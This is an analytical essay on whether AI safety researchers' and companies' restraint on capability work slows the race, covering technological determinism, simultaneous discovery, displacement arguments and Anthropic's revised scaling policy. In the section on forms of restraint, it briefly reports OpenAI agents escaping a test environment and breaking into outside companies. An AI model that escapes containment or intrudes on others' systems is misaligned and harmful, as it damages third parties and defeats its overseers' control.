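# Race dynamics and safety researchers' restraint on AI capability work

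## What restraint on capability work is and which assumptions would make it pointless

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers never intended. Some safety researchers refuse to do capability work, which is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the motive. They reason that a powerful system is more dangerous if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, so a safety researcher who also makes systems more powerful may be undoing part of their own contribution.

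Whether this restraint achieves anything depends on how the AI industry behaves. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them, is largely American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the main developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that these companies normally compete fiercely, when employees of all four signed a joint statement. Countries are racing too. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the frontier to China, where open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) are closing the gap.

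Two assumptions would undercut the case for holding back. One is that a researcher's choices don't affect the speed of the AI race. The other is that when careful people hold back, careless ones take their place.

### The forms restraint takes

In its mildest form, restraint means choosing safety problems whose solutions are unlikely to make AI systems more capable in general. Researchers may also withhold results, such as a trick that makes training cheaper. Others decline or leave jobs at frontier developers. A broader question is whether to work in AI at all, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls being haunted by it. Amodei stayed in the field and now runs Anthropic.

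Companies can also hold back by delaying the training or release of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training, Axios reported. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted its researchers' access to it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model, then still unreleased, could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

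Delaying a release slows the frontier less than delaying training does, because the company's engineers can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, unless the company locks it away, as OpenAI did with its prototype. Restraint is also different from compliance. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026, but according to Nolan it did so to comply with US export controls, so the episode is poor evidence about what developers will do voluntarily.

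Any of these forms of restraint can be unilateral, where the actor holds back whatever others do, or conditional, where it holds back only if others do or only as far as its lead allows. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Individual researchers mostly practise unilateral restraint.

### Where the idea comes from

The general principle is *differential technological development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom favored this approach because he thought probably nobody could prevent the development of a feasible technology with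 large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, but people could affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

So the principle is compatible with a good deal of technological determinism. It requires only that the order in which technologies arrive can be changed, and a few years' difference might be enough time to develop a vaccine. Bostrom also made an exception that is already an argument for wanting the right people to be ahead. Advances that help attackers and defenders equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case those countries' advantage over potential enemies is a good thing.

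The principle is hard to apply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) complains that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, is a defence, but it may also make its owner more willing to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen points out that, by this argument, building superintelligence would itself be differential technological development, but adds that few people would probably now agree.

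Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tried to give working researchers something more specific. They start from *general capabilities*, meaning accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and decision-making in typical environments. Suppose two methods improve a model's score on some measure of safety equally, but one also makes the model more capable in general. That extra general capability is a *capability externality*, a side effect of the safety research. They don't treat it as bad in itself. A more capable model may avoid more mistakes, but it may also do more damage, so its overall effect on safety is unclear.

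Their rule is that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capability (a "safety-capabilities ratio"), and that more cautious researchers should avoid general capability gains altogether. In either case, the researcher measures how much a method improves the safety measure and how much it improves a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

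Their worked example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at it, so someone could raise the anomaly-detection score just by building a better classifier. But the rest of the field was going to build better classifiers anyway, so this would not improve safety beyond what would have happened by default. Other methods pass because they raise the score without substantially raising accuracy.

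By the same test, some popular safety goals are partly capability goals. Truthfulness, on their analysis, is partly accuracy, which is plainly a capability, and partly calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty, which are better targets for safety work. Training language models on users' preferences can make the models smarter, because users prefer smarter models, even though it looks like teaching them human values.

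Safety and capability have no common unit, so the "ratio" is not really a number. The rule settles the clear cases but doesn't specify how large a safety gain would justify a given capability gain. The stricter version avoids this problem by ruling out all such trades, which seems like a drawback because it would exclude a project with a large safety benefit and a tiny effect on capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected the argument that researchers must advance capabilities in order to study the safety of advanced systems. They replied that plenty of neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. They disagreed, too, with teams who say they must race ahead because their motives are the purest. They called it "highly dubious" that a team could gain a large and lasting advantage over the whole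 field, and said that even a team with such an advantage might reduce risk more by putting its resources into safety research.

### The two claims

The first assumption, the *structural claim*, is about what determines how fast frontier AI advances. In the argument below, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems.

1. Compute, investment and competition set the pace of the frontier.
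2. One researcher's choices leave all three as they were.
3. So a researcher who holds back does not change when a capability arrives.
4. Changing when it arrives, relative to safety, was the point of holding back.
5. So holding back is pointless.

The second, the *displacement claim*, concerns who fills the gap.

1. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the leader's care affects how dangerous the result is.
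2. When a careful actor holds back, a less careful one takes its place.
3. So holding back makes the result more dangerous.

Restraint is useless if the structural argument is right and harmful if the displacement argument is right. The claim that restraint is harmful is stronger, so it needs stronger evidence.

The structural claim also supports capability researchers less than it seems to. If the frontier advances at the same speed without a given researcher, then that researcher's capability work achieves no more than their restraint would, and a safety researcher gives up nothing by leaving such work to others. (The reply about waiting for the rest of the field relies on this point.) In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that scientists often call cuts to their funding futile because somebody else will do the research, but almost never object to an increase on the same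 grounds. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

The same passage includes a simple model of how a decent person ends up building something harmful. A technology brings a benefit *B* to whoever develops it and a larger harm *H* to everybody. If somebody else will develop it anyway, *H* happens regardless, so even a fairly altruistic person may as well develop it and get *B*.

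The argument depends entirely on somebody else building the technology anyway, and a slight extension of Bostrom's model shows how likely that has to be. Let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives just as soon without this developer. Holding back then gives up *B* and prevents, on average, (1 − *p*) × *H* of harm. If *H* is a thousand times *B*, holding back is still the better choice at *p* = 0.998, when somebody else will almost certainly build the technology just as soon, because it prevents harm worth 2*B* and gives up only *B*.

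Under the displacement claim, the replacement is less careful and causes a larger harm, *H′*. Holding back then reduces the expected harm only if *p* × *H′* is less than *H*. If the replacement is twice as dangerous, *p* must be below one half. This calculation is crude, and it makes restraint look better than it is by counting a delayed arrival as harmless. But it shows that the two claims are about different quantities, so evidence for one needn't be evidence for the other.

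In practice, too, either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the structural claim is true and a careful company leaves the frontier. The pace stays the same, but the exit may change who leads, and the structural claim doesn't settle whether the new leader is less careful. Now suppose instead that a careful company with a six-month lead stops training and its nearest rival carries on as before. The frontier doesn't advance for six months, so the structural claim was false of that company. The rival then takes over, and if it is careless, the displacement claim was true. In that case, somebody has to judge whether the delay was worth having a worse leader.

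A developer can defend working at the frontier by claiming both that its work doesn't speed up the race and that its presence makes the race safer. These claims are compatible, but it is hard for both to be true, because the developer has to be too small a part of the competition to affect its pace yet large enough to affect who leads.

### Levels and outcomes

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from applying a claim about researchers to companies, or a claim about companies to countries. If an engineer leaves the leading developer and an equally skilled replacement starts the following week, the next model arrives on schedule. The structural claim is then true of the engineer, but it doesn't follow that it is true of the company. If the whole company stopped training, new applicants elsewhere could not make up for its missing staff and compute, and the frontier would not advance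 until a competitor caught up.

The displacement claim shifts in the same way. For a departing engineer, the replacement is another applicant, and for a company it is the next company, quite possibly one in the same city under the same laws. For the United States it would presumably be China, and the size of the gap and the follower's likely behaviour then become different questions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a displacement claim about countries, so how easily one company replaces another has no bearing on it.

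Restraint can also affect different outcomes in AI: when a capability arrives, who has it first, and how carefully they build it. In reply to the futility argument, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that even if every important technology eventually gets built, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". The structural claim is only about when a capability arrives. The displacement claim is about who has it first, and about care only insofar as that depends on who is first.

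But developers can take more or less care even if the date and the leader stay the same. A company might test a model for three months or for three days, depending on how closely a rival is following. Amodei gives the level of care the most weight, arguing that the danger depends on what safeguards developers build, how well they can look inside a model, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. A researcher whose departure would delay nothing might still affect how much testing gets done, by staying or by leaving.

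### Four views

People who accept or reject these claims hold roughly four positions. Some think compute, money and competition set the pace of AI development whatever researchers choose. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes as far as to call the course of civilization more or less fixed in advance. Others think restraint by careful developers hands the lead to careless ones. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for withdrawing its promise to halt development if its safety measures fell behind, saying that otherwise "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

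Some disagree with both positions and argue that restraint matters because the participants themselves make the race. In *Technocalvinism*, for example, Drago rejects total determinism and maintains that differential technological development is achievable. Others want developers to slow down only together, or only as far as their lead over competitors allows. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement leaned this way. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make *pacing* possible, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it.

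## The view that compute, money and competition set the pace whatever researchers choose

The structural claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course people can do little to change. Its fullest recent defence for AI is the essay by Barnett and colleagues, who founded the startup Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, aiming to automate the entire economy, according to the launch announcement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress. When one of them announced the move, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor, Fortune reported.

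### Why the course might be fixed

Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses, and nobody could light a house with electricity before generators existed. They call this web of dependencies a *tech tree*, a term familiar from strategy games like *Civilization*, in which each discovery unlocks others. (The story goes that the game's designer threw the tree together on cursory research and meant to make the real one later, as Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* recounts.)

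Barnett and colleagues then argue that an invention arrives soon after its preconditions do. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of extracting aluminium with electricity. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that the world first had enough compute for such a model around 2020, about two years earlier.

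Societies that had never met also ended up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used the concept of zero, and had tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the problem tend to find it.

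Some societies refuse technologies, but Barnett and colleagues think this is easy only where a substitute is nearly as good. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydropower. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning is harder to square with this view, because the world has held back from it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anybody a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

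AI that can do any job would be the extreme case of a technology without a substitute. A country that refused it would fall far behind, so some country will build it. The only choice left is whether to speed up its arrival or wait for others to do so.

### Simultaneous discovery

The argument from double inventions is much older than AI. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. However, nobody can know in advance what the invention will be.

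Robert K. Merton, another sociologist, called these cases *multiples* and discoveries that only one person had made *singletons*. In 1961 he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the singletons are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the passage and gives one of its supporting cases, that of Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after he died, and other scientists made them again. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) noted that historians, engineers, lawyers and Marxists had all rediscovered the idea of multiples itself over the previous century and a half.

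More recently, *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Lemley, uses surveys of hundreds of important technologies to argue that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Many of the exceptions came from laboratory accidents or mistakes.

Merton still thought great scientists mattered. He held that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to match one genius. If so, losing a genius could delay those discoveries for a long time.

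### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples (discoveries that more than one person made independently) shows that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the discoveries that only one person made. The historical record also omits inventions that people could have made in 1850 but never did, so it is a poor guide to how often the preconditions for an invention were in place and nobody made it.

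Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looks for studies that also count discoveries made by only one person or team. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said this had happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten is about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, in structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every finished protein model in a shared database. Patent disputes suggest a far lower figure, around 0.02% of applications.

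These numbers give a rough idea of what happens when a scientist drops a project. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the same idea in any year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. On this estimate, most dropped ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years.

But most ideas aren't very important, and the important ones attract many researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If the annual chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 10%, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years is 12%. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are fairly sure to be found by someone, but that lesser ideas are not.

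In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. Potter found multiple serious attempts or workable descriptions for 105 of them, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72. This high rate supports the determinists, but Potter found no second effort for about 85 of the inventions. Some of those may look like singletons only because other people stopped trying once they heard that someone had succeeded.

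Wars avoid that problem because they sometimes prevent scientists from hearing about each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides in the First World War and found that their topics diverged further as the war went on. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had struggled with one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

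For AI, this evidence makes the structural claim most plausible when an advance is obviously valuable. If one engineer finds a cheaper way to train large models and keeps quiet about it, an engineer at a rival company is probably already looking for the same thing. The claim is much weaker for ideas whose importance nobody has recognised yet, and Clancy thinks progress on these is fragile. (Potter is less worried, since the 190 inventions include some whose importance became clear only later, but admits that this is weak evidence.) So a researcher with a strange idea has more reason to consider withholding it than one working on a crowded problem.

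### How researchers make the argument

For an engineer deciding whether to join an AI company, the relevant version of the argument is that other people already have the idea, somebody else will take the job, and the supply of chips determines when the next model arrives anyway.

Merton saw the weakness in this view's claim about ideas. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If the number working on it keeps falling, Merton warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for some time. He was warning funders who wanted to eliminate duplicate research, but researchers who withdraw by choice have the same effect.

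A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much one group's withdrawal delays a solution. Suppose *n* groups work on a problem independently, each with the same small chance of solving it in any given month. The average wait for a solution is proportional to 1/*n*, so if one group withdraws, the wait grows by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). With two groups, the wait doubles. With 50 groups, it gets about 2% longer if one withdraws and doubles if 25 do. Real groups differ in ability and learn from each other, which the model leaves out. Still, it suggests that one group's withdrawal has a small but nonzero effect in a crowded field, that these small effects add up, and that the effect of a single withdrawal may be large when only a few groups can do the work.

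When a researcher refuses a job, the company loses only the difference between what that applicant and the next one would contribute. Drago, the co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks this difference can be enormous, because few people can push the frontier forward and money does not reliably buy progress without them. Drago cites Meta, which offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when that failed, reportedly added another half a billion.

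This is good evidence that Meta considered the researcher hard to replace. It is weaker evidence about the overall pace of AI, because a company may pay that much just to gain on its competitors, and a researcher who moves between developers may leave the overall pace unchanged. But a researcher who gives up capability work entirely takes those skills away from every developer, so if people with those skills are as scarce as Drago believes, their restraint does slow AI progress.

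The argument about chips is the strongest of the three, because no amount of talent could have trained GPT-4 without enough compute. But compute only limits how early a model can arrive, and the model may arrive much later. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-4 existed about two years before the model did. They treat two years as a short time, and it is short in the history of technology, but it is quite long for somebody who wants safety research to get ahead.

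People also decided to spend money on all those chips. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. ChatGPT set off the investment boom, although most people at OpenAI hadn't expected it to succeed. A determinist can answer that somebody else would have done all this a little later. That may be right, but working out how much later requires measuring what compute and ideas each contribute.

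### Whether societies can steer technology

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations reached independently. Drago replies that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draft animals. Drago doesn't find that convincing, since people can push handcarts.

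Carts eventually arrived with the Spanish, and a determinist could say that the delay left the Aztecs weaker when they met a rival. This fits the view that societies that pass up useful technologies suffer for it when they face competition. The delay also shows that a society can go without an obviously useful technology for centuries when no competitor is close.

Drago's more general complaint is that nothing could count as evidence against the theory, because its defenders can call any technology that people develop inevitable and say that any other had a substitute, offered too little advantage, or will be developed later. That is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat their exceptions, because they judge how decisive a technology is after seeing whether it was developed. But researchers could test the theory by rating the advantages of new technologies now and later checking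 which ones countries gave up.

Another problem with relying on substitutes is that people can create them. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it made no commercial sense, and it now competes on cost. Drago hopes something similar could happen with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. But renewable energy had decades to catch up, and Drago accepts that AI may allow much less time.

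Another objection to determinism is that influence is very uneven and a few people at critical moments can change the course of history. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. On this view, if history is so sensitive to individuals, small differences should multiply over time and technological histories should diverge.

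Petrov's decision shows how much can depend on one person, but it affected whether there would be a war and had little effect on whether anyone would invent a better missile. The closest parallel in AI is probably someone deciding whether to release a model after an alarming test. A researcher choosing between two jobs is in a different position, and Petrov's example doesn't show that every career decision matters as much as his did.

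### From "it will be invented" to "my choice does not matter"

Even if determinists are right that AI that can do every job is certain to arrive at some point, restraint could still affect when it arrives, what arrives before it and what it is like.

Barnett and colleagues agree with their critics about timing more than their rhetoric suggests. They say that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", which concedes that delay is possible. They also want to speed AI up, because it could bring medical cures and material abundance sooner, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If an engineer can bring the date forward by joining Mechanize, then declining leaves it later than it would have been. Drago compares the invitation to Marx's pamphlet, which was written to bring about a workers' revolution that Marx called a law of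 history. A company that only wanted a share of the profits could recruit people for something inevitable without contradiction, but Barnett and colleagues are arguing that it should happen sooner.

So their essay gives little support to the structural claim as it applies to researchers. Even if it is right about every invention of the next two centuries, one company, or even one person, could still change when an invention arrives by a year. The better argument for the claim is the one about crowded fields, which depends on how many other groups could do the same work and how soon.

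Barnett and colleagues believe that humanity will develop technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses, but their tech tree doesn't imply this. Dependencies fix the order of inventions within a branch but not between branches, so two independent branches with three inventions each can be completed in 20 different orders. Drago makes the same point about weapons, noting that nobody needs to make bigger arrows before making bigger shields. In AI, how freely people can choose the order depends on how much safety work can be done without more capable systems. A safety method that needs a more capable model to work on is on the same branch as that model and has to come after it.

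Barnett and colleagues expect competition to favor AI that replaces workers, even if people first build AI that assists them. Their best argument is that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a company could make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago answers that assistants have many more potential customers, so their makers could improve them faster, but only while ordinary people still earn enough to buy them. Neither side can prove its forecast, as Drago acknowledges. Simultaneous discovery adds little support for Barnett and colleagues' forecast, because inventors can arrive at the same technology in different forms. Potter counts the steam turbine as a simultaneous discovery, for instance, although Gustaf de Laval's turbine of 1882 was a different type from the one Charles Parsons invented in 1884.

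In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of determinism but still thinks how change happens matters. Keller believes that how a society produces things largely shapes what it is like, and that Britain was always going to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller argues that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt and prepare, which increases every risk of the transition. Keller doesn't favour delay in general, since slowing self-driving cars or medical advances would also lead to deaths, and doesn't want to stop American AI progress unilaterally.

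Some people refuse capability work because they don't want to take part in something they consider harmful. That reason applies even if their refusal doesn't slow AI progress. Drago holds that people remain responsible for their choices whatever their incentives.

Barnett and colleagues' case for accelerating depends on their belief that faster automation would be good, and Keller complains that they give this only a paragraph and a half. Drawing on a long podcast interview, Zvi infers that they also believe that human-level AI is fairly far off, that the problems it brings will be easy to handle, and that acceleration won't make those problems harder. He rejects these beliefs but thinks anyone who held them would naturally found a company like Mechanize. A safety researcher who expects the problems to be hard, and to get harder with less time, could accept everything Barnett and colleagues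 say about inevitability and still decide not to join them.

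## The view that restraint by careful developers hands the lead to careless ones

Some developers build advanced AI even though they expect it to be dangerous, and Anthropic is the best-known example. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

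The bet accepts a good deal of what the determinists believe and adds the displacement claim.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rivals who would gain from a careful developer's restraint are less careful.
2. Those rivals would fill the gap, reaching the same capabilities not much later.
3. A place at the frontier gives a developer research access and influence that it couldn't have from behind.
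4. The careful developer's participation doesn't speed everyone up by more than all this is worth.

A rough formula can compare the risks of staying in the race and leaving it. Let *q* be the probability that a careful developer's exit puts a less careful one in the lead, and *d* the extra risk of catastrophe under that new leader. Let *i* be the risk that the careful developer removes through its research and influence, and *a* the risk it adds by speeding everyone up. Staying reduces risk if *q* × *d* + *i* is greater than *a*. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless leader would add 10 percentage points of risk and an exit has a 30% chance of producing one. Staying then avoids 3 points. If research and influence remove another point, staying is the better choice as long as it adds less than 4 points through speed. If the next developer in line is just as careful, *d* is zero, and staying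 reduces risk only if research and influence remove more risk than the extra speed adds.

Developers differ in how careful they are. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that some AI companies had been disturbingly negligent about the sexualization of children in their current models, and he doubted that they would handle harder dangers any better. Companies also differ in how they protect against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous answers, which in some models account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Some rivals run similar filters and others don't. Nothing requires a company to keep them, so Amodei fears that companies will drop them to save money.

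But the argument also holds only if careless companies would take the lead when a careful one stops. A developer with weak protections can set the pace, as Anthropic fears, only if it is also one of the fastest. If Anthropic stopped, the lead would most likely pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's. So *d* is the difference between Anthropic and those two companies, which is probably a good deal smaller than the difference between Anthropic and the least careful company in the industry.

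It is also unclear how soon rivals would build what a careful developer chose not to. Amodei writes that the formula for powerful AI is very simple, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". That allows for some delay, and anyone deciding whether to pause would want to know whether it would be a week or a year.

### Why safety research might need frontier models

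Anthropic's early statement of strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gives the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers may not be able to study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

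*The Checklist*, a later plan for AI safety work at Anthropic, lists ways the company could lose this access, such as failing to find enough compute, botching a major training run, or missing a change in how developers build models.

This is a good argument for having a frontier model to study. It is a weaker argument for selling one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, so a company can learn from a strong model without releasing it. (Somebody still has to pay for the next model, which is where customers come in.)

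The argument also doesn't require a careful developer to be first. A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. This account is second-hand, but the position makes sense, because a model a few months behind the best one probably has most of the same problems.

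Anthropic recognised in 2023 that safety-motivated work might speed up dangerous technology. It therefore generally didn't publish its capability research, and it began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These precautions limit how much rivals learn from Anthropic. They do much less to reduce competition, because a rival losing customers to Claude has a reason to spend more whether or not Anthropic publishes its methods. Critics also accuse companies like Anthropic of helping to start the race.

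The company's position has also changed since 2023. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. Anthropic's safety policy now includes a plan for being clearly ahead of everybody. A developer with a clear lead can no longer defend its speed by saying that it only follows others, so it needs another justification, presumably the money and influence that come with being first.

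### The promise to pause and its withdrawal

*Core views* also announced that Anthropic would commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic made that commitment in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

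Anthropic's policy included the displacement claim from the start, but only as an exception. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. The second version, of October 2024, greatly broadened the exception to cover cases in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

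In version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, known as ASL-3, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it turned stricter measures that it had once required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry. These include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

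Anthropic's reason for the policy change was the danger that careless rivals would overtake it, which it called a collective action problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The change therefore rests on a forecast about rivals, since Anthropic had not actually paused and been overtaken by a careless competitor.

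The change upset people who had taken the promise literally. One commenter on the announcement wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. The commenter had also argued for years that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers on the planned schedule, and recalled employees dismissing this. Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

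The displacement claim depends on the careful developer being more careful than its rivals, so each safeguard that it makes conditional on their behaviour weakens the claim. If it gave up every burdensome precaution to keep its place, it would no longer have a reason to want that place. Anthropic is a long way from that, since it lowered none of its existing safeguards. But anyone who defends its presence at the frontier has to be able to name precautions that it would keep even if that meant losing the lead.

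### Why Anthropic would not pause alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Speaking only for himself, he says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that it is mainly about correcting design flaws.

One flaw in the old policy was that it seemed to require the impossible. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. The research organisation RAND says the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security agencies.

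The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that it could still place Claude Opus 4.6 below a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this and the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like.

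Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause depends on his belief that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would treat it as an opportunity. He also denies that the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither competed. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit a unilateral pause too, so he seems to mean that these companies wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if they could have one. That is much more pessimistic than the usual claim that companies are trapped in a race, and he offers no public evidence for it.

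Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite because of what he calls the "grey zone", the long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky writes that a company that paused in such conditions would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a proposal to end the race without a winner is most credible when it comes from the leader.

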